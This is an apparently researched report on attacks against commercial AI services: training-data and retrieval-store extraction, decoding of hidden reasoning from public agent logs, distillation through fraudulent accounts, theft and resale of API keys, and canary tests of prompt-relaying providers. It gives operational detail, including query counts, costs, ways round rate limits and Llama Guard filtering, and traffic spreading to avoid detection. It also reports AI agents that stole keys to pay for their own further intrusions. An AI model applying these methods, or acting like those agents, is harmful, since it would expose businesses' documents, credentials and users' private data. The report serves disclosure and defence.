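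The list of forbidden tokens looks like the best compromise, because customers keep their scores and the attacker loses the tool the attack depends on. The scores would still reveal some information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that a predictor trained on as few as 100 examples could use the top 20 logits to predict, better than chance, details that the question to the model hadn't asked about. That could matter to a business that passes scores on to its own users, but it is a much smaller leak than a layer of weights.

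### Training text from ChatGPT

Hiding scores does not protect training data that a model has memorised and returns as ordinary text. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) measured how much of this data they could recover from several models, including gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so the team collected nine terabytes of text from public datasets, mostly web pages. They counted an output as memorised if it contained at least 50 consecutive tokens that also appeared in this collection. News articles too recent to be in the training data never shared more than 25 consecutive tokens with older text, apart from quotations, so matches of 50 are unlikely to be coincidences.

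ChatGPT at first seemed to be the safest model the researchers tested. In response to the prompts that worked on other models, only 0.02% of its output tokens belonged to memorised passages. The researchers then found a kind of request that disrupted its chat behaviour and made it produce text resembling raw web pages. Memorised text appeared about 150 times as often in response to these requests. With $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters.

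Nasr and colleagues checked 15,000 outputs and found that 16.9% contained memorised personal information, such as email addresses and phone numbers. With their $200 budget, they probably extracted only a small part of what the model had memorised. A cautious statistical estimate put the total at at least 1.5 million different 50-token sequences. They thought the total was more likely to be hundreds of millions, or about a gigabyte of text, based on a comparison with an open model that they had queried far more often.

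An attacker couldn't choose which passages to recover. They came out at random among a lot of nonsense, and someone without a huge collection of web text would have to guess which came from the training data. Nasr and colleagues tested a filter for identifying them, searched the web by hand for the outputs it selected, and found a little over 30% of them. Most of the recovered text had been public at some point, and the experiment didn't recover prompts from OpenAI's customers. A business would face a greater risk if it trained a model on its own confidential records and let outsiders query it.

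Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the attack on 30 August 2023, worked with it on a fix and waited 90 days before publishing. The attack didn't work on any other production model they tried. The fix may not have removed the memorised text. When they gave the chat model the beginning of a passage it had already reproduced, it completed the passage correctly only 3.5% of the time. A related model with less chat training, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, succeeded 75% of the time. Chat training had made the text harder to extract but hadn't erased it, and a standard privacy test on the chat model would have missed the memorised text.

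### Documents from retrieval systems

A company that wants a chatbot to answer questions about its own documents often keeps them in a searchable store instead of training a model on them. Software finds the passages closest to each question and adds them to the prompt. An attacker who gets the chatbot to print those passages obtains the company's current documents, which may be more sensitive than old web pages.

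The attack in *SNAPRAG* repeatedly alters passages it has already obtained to create new queries, favouring those that differ most from earlier ones so that it reaches parts of the store it hasn't seen. The researchers tested it on five systems that they ran on their own machines, each storing 1,000 passages from public datasets. Recovering half of a store took 208 to 997 queries. With a limit of 1,000 or 2,000 queries, depending on the system, the attack recovered 69% to 97% of the passages.

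Two older attacks, PirateRAG and RAGThief, usually needed more queries, but they didn't always cost more. The table shows two cases in which they cost less. The costs are estimates based on the token counts from the tests, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

| Passages | Attack | Queries to recover half | Input tokens | Output tokens | Estimated bill | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
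| Wikipedia | SNAPRAG | 953 | 905,000 | 975,000 | $11.56 | 25 hours |
| Wikipedia | PirateRAG | 1,610 | 1,049,000 | 888,000 | $10.98 | 11 hours |
| Covid research | SNAPRAG | 209 | 814,000 | 681,000 | $8.43 | 25 hours |
| Covid research | RAGThief | 260 | 962,000 | 565,000 | $7.57 | 6 hours |

SNAPRAG sent 41% fewer queries than PirateRAG in the Wikipedia test, but it drew longer answers, and output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens. It also took more than twice as long, because it spent most of the time computing its next queries locally. The bills exclude the second language model that the older attacks use to write their queries. At the same prices, that model would add $72 for PirateRAG and $8 for RAGThief, making SNAPRAG much cheaper overall. An attacker who runs the second model on their own hardware avoids these charges.

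The cost depends far more on the model than on the attack. SNAPRAG's Wikipedia test would cost 58 cents at the prices of GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's cheap model, and $57.79 at those of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship. The attacker may not have to pay, because if a company offers a free chatbot that runs on a hosted model, the provider bills the company for the queries used to steal its documents.

The researchers added Llama Guard 3, a model that checks prompts and answers for harmful content, and it gave uneven protection. It blocked between 1% and 41% of SNAPRAG's queries, and the attack still recovered between 51% and 96% of the passages. The filter did best on the Wikipedia passages, but it classified half of the queries it blocked there as hateful, probably because of the topics in the retrieved text. Because it was detecting harmful content rather than theft, it would give little help to a company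 whose documents cover blander subjects.

### Hidden reasoning in public logs

Reasoning models write long working notes before they answer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hide these notes, partly because competitors could use them for distillation. In an experiment cited in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026), a small model trained on GPT-5.4 mini's answers scored 68.4% on a mathematics test. Adding even an approximate reconstruction of the hidden notes to the training data raised the score to 76.0%.

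To avoid storing the notes, the providers send them to the customer's software in encrypted blocks that the customer can't read, and the software returns the blocks with the next request. Developers often publish logs of their AI agents' work, for instance so that others can reproduce a result, and many of these logs contain the blocks.

Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 public logs from GitHub and Hugging Face and decoded 315,320 blocks. They had no original text to check the results against, but in separate tests the length of the decoded text closely matched the number of reasoning tokens the provider reported. A language model then labelled any private data.

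It found 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials. Some of these belonged to fictional people in benchmark tasks. The logs of real users alone contained 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens, 7 private keys and 30 personal email addresses. Private data appeared in only 0.3% of the blocks but in 4.9% of the logs, because each log has many blocks.

Of 704 private items from real users, 64 appeared only in the hidden reasoning, and the rest were also exposed in the readable part of the logs. Those 64 are the most worrying because their owners had no way to find them before publishing the logs. Some may have remained after an attempt to remove them, since a model asked to clean secrets out of a log may list them in its hidden reasoning while working out what to delete.

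The whole project, including experiments on other uses of the decoded text, cost about $30,000 in API charges. Panfilov and colleagues estimate that decoding 10,000 long blocks would cost about $720, or seven cents each. The decoding required no queries to the model that produced the reasoning, so a provider watching that model for suspicious traffic might have seen none.

In May 2026, the cryptographer Matthew Green told the providers that customers could reuse the blocks outside their original conversations. According to Green, the providers didn't accept that this had security implications. Panfilov and colleagues later sent the providers their full method and early results from the public logs. All of the providers acknowledged the report. The same attacks then stopped working, and by August the team could no longer reproduce its main results.

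Panfilov and colleagues recommend that providers tie each block to the account and conversation that produced it, or keep the reasoning on their own servers and give the customer only a reference number. The second option keeps the blocks out of public logs, but a provider that has promised not to store a customer's data may be unable to use it. The researchers also advise developers to delete the blocks before publishing a log if the agent has handled anything private. A fix by the provider doesn't secure credentials in logs that are already public, because anyone who decoded a block before the fix can keep using an API key from it until the owner revokes the key, and the owner may not know that it was there.

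## Attacks that providers and security firms have observed

### Distillation through fraudulent accounts

Researchers who copied commercial models mostly used their own accounts and told the providers what they had found, but a company that wants to copy a competitor's model has reason to hide its identity. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic believes they wanted the answers as training material. Each exchange, a prompt and its answer, counts as one query.

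| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts asked for | How Anthropic identified the sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning; grades for other answers; replies to political questions that would pass Chinese censorship | Synchronised accounts with shared payment methods; request metadata that led to individual researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers, image understanding | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
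| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools by AI agents | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing that matched the company's public product plans |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the three companies got around this through proxy services, which resell access from large networks of accounts. The operators replace each account that Anthropic bans and mix distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

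The individual prompts looked harmless. In an approximate example from Anthropic, the sender tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning, which many businesses might request. But hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations on such a prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Anthropic also saw that when it released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting data, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours.

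The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaigns lasted, but over three months that many would be about seven a day, no more than an ordinary user might send. A limit on each account can't stop such a campaign, because no account needs to come near the limit. A limit of 60 requests a minute, for example, would let an account send all 670 in about 11 minutes.

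Distillers lose nothing by dividing their queries among many accounts, since one training example doesn't depend on the answer to another. Spreading the queries also means that the operator loses little when one account is suspended. If each query had a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting its account suspended, about 94% of the accounts would complete their 670 queries.

The average number of exchanges per account differed greatly between the companies. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, which implies at least 3,400 exchanges per account. The other two companies would then have averaged fewer than 600.

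The three companies Anthropic named in February and Alibaba, which it accused later, didn't answer CNBC's requests for comment, according to Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*. Outsiders have little to check the accusations against because Anthropic's post contains no logs or account records. Anthropic says industry partners saw the same actors in some cases but doesn't name the partners.

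Anthropic also sells the product it says the companies copied, and it cites the campaigns to argue for export controls on advanced chips. It claims that these Chinese developers' fast progress depends in significant part on capabilities taken from American models. Its figures only weakly support this claim for DeepSeek. If each answer had 1,000 tokens, 150,000 exchanges would yield 150 million tokens, which could help in the last stages of training but probably explain little of a model's general ability. The case is stronger for MiniMax, which had more than 80 times as many exchanges.

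### Heavier use of each account

Anthropic published further accusations in September 2026, with much larger numbers. The figures for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, are in The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), and those for Moonshot are in The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*.

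| Period | Attributed to | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before late February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
| May to July 2026 | Moonshot | Over 23 million | 5,380 | About 4,300 |
| May to July 2026 | Alibaba | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 | About 43,000 |

The average for Alibaba may be too high, because the 3,500 accounts could be only those active at the peak, when traffic reached nearly three million exchanges a day. Each account would then have averaged about 860 exchanges a day, or one every 100 seconds. A limit of 60 requests a minute would allow a hundred times as many, so moderate rate limits wouldn't have stopped Alibaba's accounts either. However, accounts that send hundreds of prompts every day for weeks are easier to notice than accounts that send seven a day.

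Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded their own customers' live conversations to Claude and used the answers as training data. The Free Press Journal reports that Moonshot presented Claude's answers as its own and relayed nearly 300,000 customer requests in one ten-day period. If that period was typical, relayed requests made up roughly an eighth of Moonshot's traffic. These requests would be hard to recognise by their content because real people wrote them for their own purposes.

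These customers didn't know that their prompts were going to an American company. In one case Anthropic describes, the relayed traffic exposed working credentials for a Russian government database. Anthropic could report such details only because it had examined the prompts. Examining prompts to detect distillation raises the same privacy problem as stateful detection.

A distiller may not need to query the target model. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime, another Chinese developer, trained on Claude transcripts that it bought from data vendors. It also alleges that MiniMax used a shell company to sell access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. OpenAI and Google have reported similar attempts to copy their models, according to Adevărul.

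### Checking who opens an account

Anthropic's response in February included using software to recognise distillation patterns, sharing technical indicators with other companies, and working to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models. It also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes fraudsters exploited most often.

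Verification makes each account more expensive to obtain. If it adds $10 per account, in forged documents or payments to people who lend their names, 24,000 accounts cost an extra $240,000, or 1.5 cents per exchange at the February average. For a distiller who sends 43,000 exchanges through each account, the extra cost is only about 0.02 cents per exchange. Verification therefore works best together with monitoring that makes heavy use of a single account risky. It also burdens honest students, researchers and small companies, who have to pass the same checks.

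Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says the supply of stolen payment cards and compromised accounts makes verification harder. He says some organisations, including Moonshot, create tens or even hundreds of thousands of accounts. This is far more than the 5,380 in the September report, which may include only accounts that Anthropic could link to a particular campaign. Klein thinks the practice is very hard to stop completely but still worth slowing down.

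Prices on criminal forums are an indirect measure of how hard accounts are to get. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy* (2026) reports Google's finding that average prices for accounts with AI services more than doubled in 2026. Better verification may have raised prices by reducing supply, but growing demand could also have raised them.

### Traffic on stolen keys

An attacker can get around identity checks by stealing a key from a customer who has already passed them. In 2024, the cloud security company Sysdig introduced the term LLMjacking for using stolen access to run language models on someone else's account.

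In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) followed two corporate keys that attackers had stolen by breaching a platform for AI developers. Both work for Wiz, a cloud security company that Google owns. Within 30 minutes of the theft, someone tested each key with a single call, during a one-minute sweep through keys from several organisations. For days afterwards, each key was used for 14 to 120 calls a day, apparently by a program that checked whether the key still worked.

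After four days, the thieves sent one call to each of many models to see which ones the first key could reach. The bulk traffic began a few hours later. Over the next 30 hours they made about 800,000 calls to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models from many developers, until the owner secured the key. About 90% of the calls succeeded. The key let the thieves spread traffic across Amazon's regions, so rate limits blocked only about 6% of the calls.

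Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports Wiz's finding that the second key, which had tighter restrictions, turned up after seven days in what looked like a pool of access for resale. A single internet address then made about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours, and more than a million succeeded.

Google's threat researchers observed a thief who made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours (Help Net Security, *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*). CrowdStrike, which sells security software, recorded the most intense burst, in which an intruder sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the service began to limit them (Shivam, *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*).

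| Case | Calls | Period | Average per hour | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiz, first key | About 800,000 | 30 hours | 27,000 | Over $100,000 for both Wiz keys, at list prices |
| Wiz, second key | About 1.7 million | 13 hours | 131,000 | Included above |
| Google | Over 500,000 | Under 8 hours | Over 62,500 | Nearly $1 million |
| CrowdStrike | Nearly 200,000 | 2 minutes | 6 million, if it had continued | Not given |

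A stolen corporate key can replace a large network of fraudulent accounts. The second key in Wiz's study delivered about 77,000 successful calls an hour. The traffic that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba came from thousands of accounts and averaged about 125,000 calls an hour at its peak.

The successful calls on Wiz's two keys cost roughly six cents each. If the whole bill in Google's case came from the 500,000 calls, each cost nearly $2. More expensive models or longer prompts and answers could explain the difference.

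All of these companies have a financial interest in the subject. Wiz sells tools that find exposed keys and detect intrusions. Google sells AI models, and its subsidiary Mandiant sells break-in response services. Such firms see attacks on their own customers and tend to publish the striking ones, so the cases show what thieves can do with a key but not what they usually do. They also don't show what share of keys are stolen, because none of the firms reports how many keys it monitored without incident.

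### What a stolen key would buy an attacker

The table compares the speeds Wiz measured with the attacks researchers have published. It includes only successful calls, about 24,000 an hour for the first key and 77,000 for the second. The comparison holds only if the target answers as fast as Bedrock did and the attacker can send enough queries in parallel.

| Attack | Queries | At the first key's rate | At the second key's rate |
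|---|---|---|---|
| Altering one picture to mislead a multimodal model (VISTA) | 121 | 18 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 28 searches for text that changes a decision by Jev | 47,183 | Just under 2 hours | 37 minutes |
| Boundary Attack on one image, from labels | 1.2 million | 50 hours | 16 hours |
| The exchanges Anthropic reported in February | 16 million | 28 days | 9 days |
| Finding the width of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Up to 40 million | 69 days | 22 days |
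| Copying a small digit classifier exactly, from labels | 5.3 billion | 25 years | 8 years |

The first two attacks could easily be completed in the 30 hours when the first key carried heavy traffic. Boundary Attack would need more time than either key provided. A thief would need many keys at once, or a steady supply of new ones, for the larger attacks. The exact copy would be impractical with any realistic number of keys.

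Stealing a key saves an attacker little money on the cheapest attacks. The searches against Jev cost $2.48 and ran faster on an ordinary account than they would have at the first key's rate. Theft saves far more on distillation, where 16 million exchanges at six cents per call would cost almost $1 million.

Some providers waive the bill when thieves use a customer's stolen API key. After thieves took keys from customers of Railway, an application hosting company, Amazon and Google began issuing refunds but OpenRouter refused to, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*.

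A stolen key also lets an attacker hide behind a customer's established history. Wiz's two keys received up to 120 test calls a day for several days before the bulk traffic began. A thief could spread one VISTA attack over two days without exceeding that rate.

Heavy use of a stolen API key can go unnoticed. Over three weeks, thieves spent $600,000 worth of free credits belonging to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* explains that METR often runs large experiments, so the extra traffic didn't stand out. METR also couldn't set a spending limit on the key and received no bill that might have alerted it. A business that runs large workloads through an API could likewise overlook a theft amid its normal traffic.

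### How thieves find working keys

Security researchers use honeypots, decoy systems that look like poorly protected servers, to study how attackers search for keys. Wiz ran decoys of several AI tools, including LiteLLM, a widely used gateway. *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports that attackers looked for the gateway's master key and for the keys it held for model providers. Some asked the model behind the gateway which model it was. Wiz thinks this helped them decide whether to steal the key, use up the account's quota or move on.

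In several of the attacks, the intruders installed software that mines cryptocurrency, which would earn them money on any server. A count of attacks on AI infrastructure therefore includes many that were not aimed at models.

Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a three-stage supply chain in which scanners find exposed endpoints, a second system tests them, and a marketplace called silver.inc sells the access. By the end of January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign that searched for servers linking models to files, databases and other tools. Pillar believes the campaign's operator wanted a way into companies' internal networks.

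Amazon's decoys gave investigators an unusually direct view of the attackers. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that AI agents running on ARTEX, an open-source tool for testing network security, sent the decoys requests containing the agents' own working memory. This memory showed that the agents took keys from exposed gateways and applications, checked them and added them to a shared pool. The agents then used the pooled keys to pay for the language models they used to find more keys.

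This went on from 3 October to 5 November 2026, when Amazon says it disrupted the campaign. The records named hundreds of targets, but Amazon warns that the agents didn't necessarily breach all of them. With only moderate confidence, Amazon attributes the activity to groups linked to China. Amazon runs Bedrock, so it has a commercial interest in showing that it can find and stop such thieves.

Attackers in a second campaign that month also used stolen AI accounts to continue it. The security company CloudSEK found that they had stolen more than 50,000 credentials in ten days, including 2,989 that gave access to AI services, according to TechRadar's *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers*. Such groups use language models to steal more, and they don't need to fool or copy the models.

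Blocking suspicious internet addresses does little against these attackers. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes a campaign that used a different home or commercial connection for almost every request, with more than 220 addresses at one target. The agents were still conspicuous because they often labelled their own work as a "probe" or "pentest". McCarthy and Ramati, who also write for Wiz, count twenty further incidents at technology companies in little more than three weeks after Read and McCarthy's post. They add that requests to Wiz's response team tripled, which is evidence that both alarm and crime are rising.

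### The resale market

Most of the theft that security firms have described supplies a trade in cheap access to models. In 2024, researchers at the security company Permiso deliberately leaked an Amazon key to see how thieves would use it. Thieves first tried the key within minutes, and about 40 days later they sent more than 75,000 prompts through the account in two days. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* reports that the vast majority were sexual roleplay with invented characters, which suggests the thieves ran a chatbot service. In a separate sample of prompts from stolen accounts, Sysdig classified about 95% as roleplay.

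The resellers soon learned to divide the traffic between accounts. By early 2025, Sysdig had found a resale service that combined 55 stolen DeepSeek keys with keys for other models. According to Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys*, such services keep the use of each key low so that its owner won't notice an unusual bill. Like the distillers with fraudulent accounts, they spread their queries to avoid detection, but the accounts they use belong to real customers, who pay for the queries.

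Google describes a more specialised market in 2026, in which one group breaks into companies and another resells the access. A service called Jet Night sold an unlimited plan for about $60 a month, while comparable legitimate plans cost $100 to $250. The thief in Google's eight-hour case supplied keys to Jet Night. Jet Night would have to sell more than 16,000 monthly plans at $60 each to match the victim's bill of nearly $1 million. A reseller can make money at such prices only because it pays so little for the access.

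Some thieves also expand their access after they get in. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that one made and deleted a series of short-lived accounts inside the victim's cloud service to get around rate limits. In other cases, intruders turned on AI services that the victim had switched off, so a company can receive a large bill for models it doesn't use.

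Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says resale services can generate tens of millions of calls a day. In cases it handled, thieves used exposed keys within minutes, and the charges reached nearly $1 million before the owners stopped them.

CrowdStrike describes a different motive, which it calls cost harvesting, where an attacker uses the models mainly to run up the victim's bill. It was the most common harmful effect CrowdStrike recorded in attacks on AI systems, but it is impossible to tell from the bill alone whether the attacker meant to harm the victim or didn't care about the cost.

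### Stolen access and attacks on the models

There is little public evidence that thieves use stolen keys to search for adversarial examples or to recover a model's parameters. In CrowdStrike's case, the requests varied in length and went to several models in several regions, and many looked like they came from a reseller's customers. Someone searching for an adversarial example would more likely send many similar inputs to one model. The first of Wiz's keys was also used to call several models, although three-quarters of the successful calls went to Claude Opus models.

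Investigators often know how many calls a thief made but not what the prompts said. Permiso could read the prompts only because it had switched on logging before it leaked the key. An attack of a few hundred queries among a million resold requests would be almost impossible to find from call counts alone. Based on these reports, attacks on models probably don't cause much of the traffic, but small ones could have gone unnoticed.

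Resold access sometimes involves adversarial inputs. The chatbots in Permiso's study used jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The operators appear to have reused these jailbreaks for ordinary conversations, so the high query count came from the number of conversations and is weak evidence of how many queries it took to find a jailbreak that worked.

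Wiz's decoys also recorded attacks on AI agents through their inputs. The attackers sent instructions that would make an agent contact a server they controlled, so they could learn that the attack had worked without seeing the agent's answer. Wiz had no copy of the prompts and inferred their likely form from the programs that ran and published techniques. These attackers needed few queries per target because they could send the same instructions to many systems and wait for a reply from any of them.

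Distillation is the most plausible use of stolen keys against a model itself. OpenCode and CommandCode, two services for programmers, blamed distillation attempts for their breaches in October 2026. Railway suspects that the thieves sold its customers' keys for the same purpose. It hasn't established who bought them, and neither Wiz nor Railway has published prompts that would show whether the keys were used for distillation. A distiller and a reseller's ordinary customers can both produce heavy, varied traffic, so call counts don't distinguish them.

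### A key to private models

A customer's API key normally gives access to the same models that anyone can pay to use, but a developer's own key may give access to others. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that an employee of Elon Musk's AI company xAI accidentally published a key on GitHub that gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models, including unreleased versions of the Grok chatbot. Some of the models appeared to have been trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla.

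GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding exposed keys, alerted the employee on 2 March 2025. The key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. The code containing the key disappeared from GitHub a few hours later.

KrebsOnSecurity gives no evidence that anyone misused the key. But an attacker who found it could have tried to extract the companies' data from models that outsiders weren't supposed to query. The thieves Wiz described made at most 120 calls a day while they were only checking their keys. At that rate, an attacker could have sent about 7,000 queries between the two alerts.

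## Field tests of the companies that relay prompts

The routers, resellers and hosting companies between a customer and a model see the customer's prompts, which a thief with a stolen key normally doesn't. The customer usually has to rely on what these companies say they do with the prompts. In 2026, three research teams checked what some of these companies did. The tests measure whether a company deserves trust, not how much enterprise customers trust it. The two can differ because customers may never hear of a leak, or may leave a company that did nothing wrong after reading an alarming headline.

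### Two million planted secrets

HD Moore, who created the security-testing tool Metasploit, is chief research officer at the cybersecurity firm Dragos. From July to November 2026, he and his colleagues sent nearly two million prompts to AI services. According to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*, each prompt contained a one-time web link, a fake login and a working key to an empty Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. These are canaries, unique fake secrets that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any use of one shows that someone read the prompt.

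Moore put each secret in only one request to one provider, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which summarizes an Ars Technica report. When somebody used a key, Dragos could look up which request it came from, which model the request was for and which route it took.

A request may pass through a router, a reseller and a hosting company before it reaches the model. Dragos mapped about 2,000 routes by studying error messages, which can contain messages from further along the chain, and by watching which systems fetched images. Hundreds of the routes included a system that the researchers couldn't identify, and an ordinary customer would be even less likely to find out who ran it.

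The test needed many prompts because a thief may copy a secret and never use it. If Dragos had divided its prompts equally among the routes, each would have received about 1,000, giving Dragos a 63% chance of noticing a thief who copied every prompt but tried only one secret in 1,000. Dragos would never have noticed someone who collected the prompts to train a model without trying the keys or links. The test can therefore prove that prompts leaked, but not that a company kept them private.

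### Break-ins at hosting companies

Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, which quotes Dragos's post, reports signs that attackers had compromised at least three hosting providers. In the worst case, they took about 200 AWS keys in the second half of October. They tried some within hours and made tens of thousands of calls to Amazon's services with the keys. According to UA.News, they looked for stored files and passwords, tried to activate models in Bedrock, and added their own users to keep access. In November, the attackers' tools included ARTEX, which also ran the key-stealing agents that Amazon observed.

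Two hundred keys from two million prompts is 0.01%, which isn't a leak rate because most of the prompts presumably never passed through the compromised hosts, and Dragos could count a theft only if the thief tried the key. Attackers almost certainly also copied real customers' requests, which passed through the same systems as the test prompts.

The design gives very strong evidence that outsiders obtained the prompts, because the outsiders used secrets that existed nowhere else. The evidence for where the copying happened is weaker. Some of the stolen requests had never reached a model because the provider had rejected them first, and Moore concludes that the attackers copied requests where they entered the provider's infrastructure. Deleting every prompt as soon as the model had answered would not have prevented this theft.

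Two hosting companies have since described break-ins, according to ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves*. Together AI said an AI coding agent had exposed a credential on GitHub, which let an outsider download stored prompt samples from June and July. Phala said an attacker had compromised a server that handled requests for a DeepSeek model on 21 and 22 October, and possibly until 8 November. Phala's dates fit the theft of the 200 keys but don't prove the keys came from Phala.

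Under30CEO reports that none of the three compromised providers knew they had been breached until Dragos told them. A provider's statement that it has seen no sign of a breach is therefore weak evidence that customers' prompts are safe.

### Resellers who could read prompts

Some marketplaces for model access let resellers compete for each request and send it to the lowest bidder. Dragos found that several resellers in one marketplace could view and keep customers' prompts with standard logging features, without exploiting a flaw or getting around the marketplace's controls. Any company that handles readable prompts can do the same, so showing this didn't require an experiment. The test also provided evidence that prompts had gone from some resellers to people who then tried the canary credentials in them.

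To work out which resellers were responsible, Moore sent identical requests for the same model through different resellers and recorded whose keys were later used. If people tried ten of the keys sent through one reseller and none of those sent through another, the first reseller would be the likely source, because the model and the prompt were the same.

This comparison is stronger evidence about which route leaked the prompt than about which company did, because the two resellers may buy from different hosts, so the leak could be further along the chain. The use of a canary also doesn't show whether the reseller passed on the prompts deliberately, employed a thief or was broken into. In each case, the customer's choice of reseller exposed the prompt.

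### Links opened despite zero data retention

Zero data retention is a provider's promise not to store a customer's prompts and answers. Routers let customers request it through a setting. UA.News reports that a Chinese AI developer's systems visited the secret links in more than half of the requests that Moore sent to its models from July to October. For requests marked "zero data retention" or "no data collection", the share was about two-thirds. The settings didn't prevent the visits, but the higher share doesn't show that the settings caused more visits, because the marked requests may have taken different routes.

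Reuters later identified the developer as MiniMax, in a report The Standard carried as *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*. An internet connection in Singapore repeatedly opened links two to three days after Dragos had sent them. This happened only when requests reached MiniMax's own cloud, not when other companies ran its models independently. The model itself is therefore unlikely to have caused the visits, and the evidence linking them to MiniMax's cloud is stronger than the evidence linking the other leaks to particular companies.

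MiniMax has confirmed part of the finding. It said its security system had collected and stored links from messages that other providers forwarded, and had automatically opened some of them to check for threats. It also said it hadn't kept full conversations, had deleted the stored links, and that the activity had stopped. In the requests it examined, it found no evidence that third parties had received customers' conversations or the models' answers.

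| What Dragos observed | How far MiniMax's explanation covers it |
|---|---|
| Repeated visits from Singapore after two to three days | Covers it, if the system checked links some time after receiving them |
| Visits to links in requests marked for zero data retention | Explains why the visits happened, but confirms that MiniMax stored part of the prompt |
| A link that appeared in a workplace chat and that people's devices then opened | Not addressed |
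| Attempts to download private code named in requests | Not addressed |

Storing only the link can still expose private information, because anyone who has the sharing link to a contract, for instance, may be able to open it.

The chat incident is the hardest to explain as an automatic check. The Sentinel's *Chinese AI Services Spark Security Concerns Over Confidential Data Access* says the link had gone through a US-based provider and turned up 24 days later in a chat on Feishu, ByteDance's workplace messaging platform. Three computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. That looks like colleagues clicking on a link someone had posted. They could have been security staff discussing an address the scanner had flagged, but a customer who had asked for nothing to be stored wouldn't expect that either.

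Dragos saw the attempts to download code after the link visits appeared to stop on 22 October. It doesn't know who made the attempts or whether they obtained anything. It also noticed unusual activity from the Moscow region involving some of the links, but did not establish that anyone there had opened them. These two observations are much weaker evidence against MiniMax than the visits from Singapore.

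Some customers may not have known that MiniMax would receive their prompts. According to ENTER.CO, the hosting company Novita said a routing error had sent some requests for MiniMax's models to MiniMax's official API between 28 May and 11 November. Atlas Cloud, a US provider, deliberately used MiniMax's cloud, but chose the data centres in Singapore to avoid processing customers' data in China. Cybernews quotes Moore as explaining that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop". The first company to receive a prompt may keep its promise and still forward the prompt to another company that has made no such promise.

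### How companies withdrew trust from one another

OpenRouter responded by removing three hosting providers. It also withdrew 125 endpoints from its zero data retention list, some of them as a precaution, until they pass a validation test. It notified customers who might have been affected and said it had found no breach of its own systems.

Reports disagree about whether the three providers have been publicly named. ENTER.CO and IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商*, which both rely on the news site BleepingComputer, name Together AI, Phala and Novita. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* says that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has identified them. Even if the names are right, they may not be the three companies that Dragos believes attackers compromised, because Novita admitted to a routing error, not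 a break-in.

Atlas Cloud stopped forwarding requests to MiniMax. It told customers who had used the M3, M2.7 or M3.1 Flash models to treat any secret in their prompts as exposed. ENTER.CO reports that Atlas Cloud also voluntarily took its own models off OpenRouter while it completed security tests.

The companies lost suppliers or sales because of these decisions, which show that trust can decline without disappearing. OpenRouter stopped relying on three providers altogether, while the 125 endpoints lost only their approval for the most sensitive requests. OpenRouter will also run its own canary tests, so a provider's promise will no longer be enough to earn that approval.

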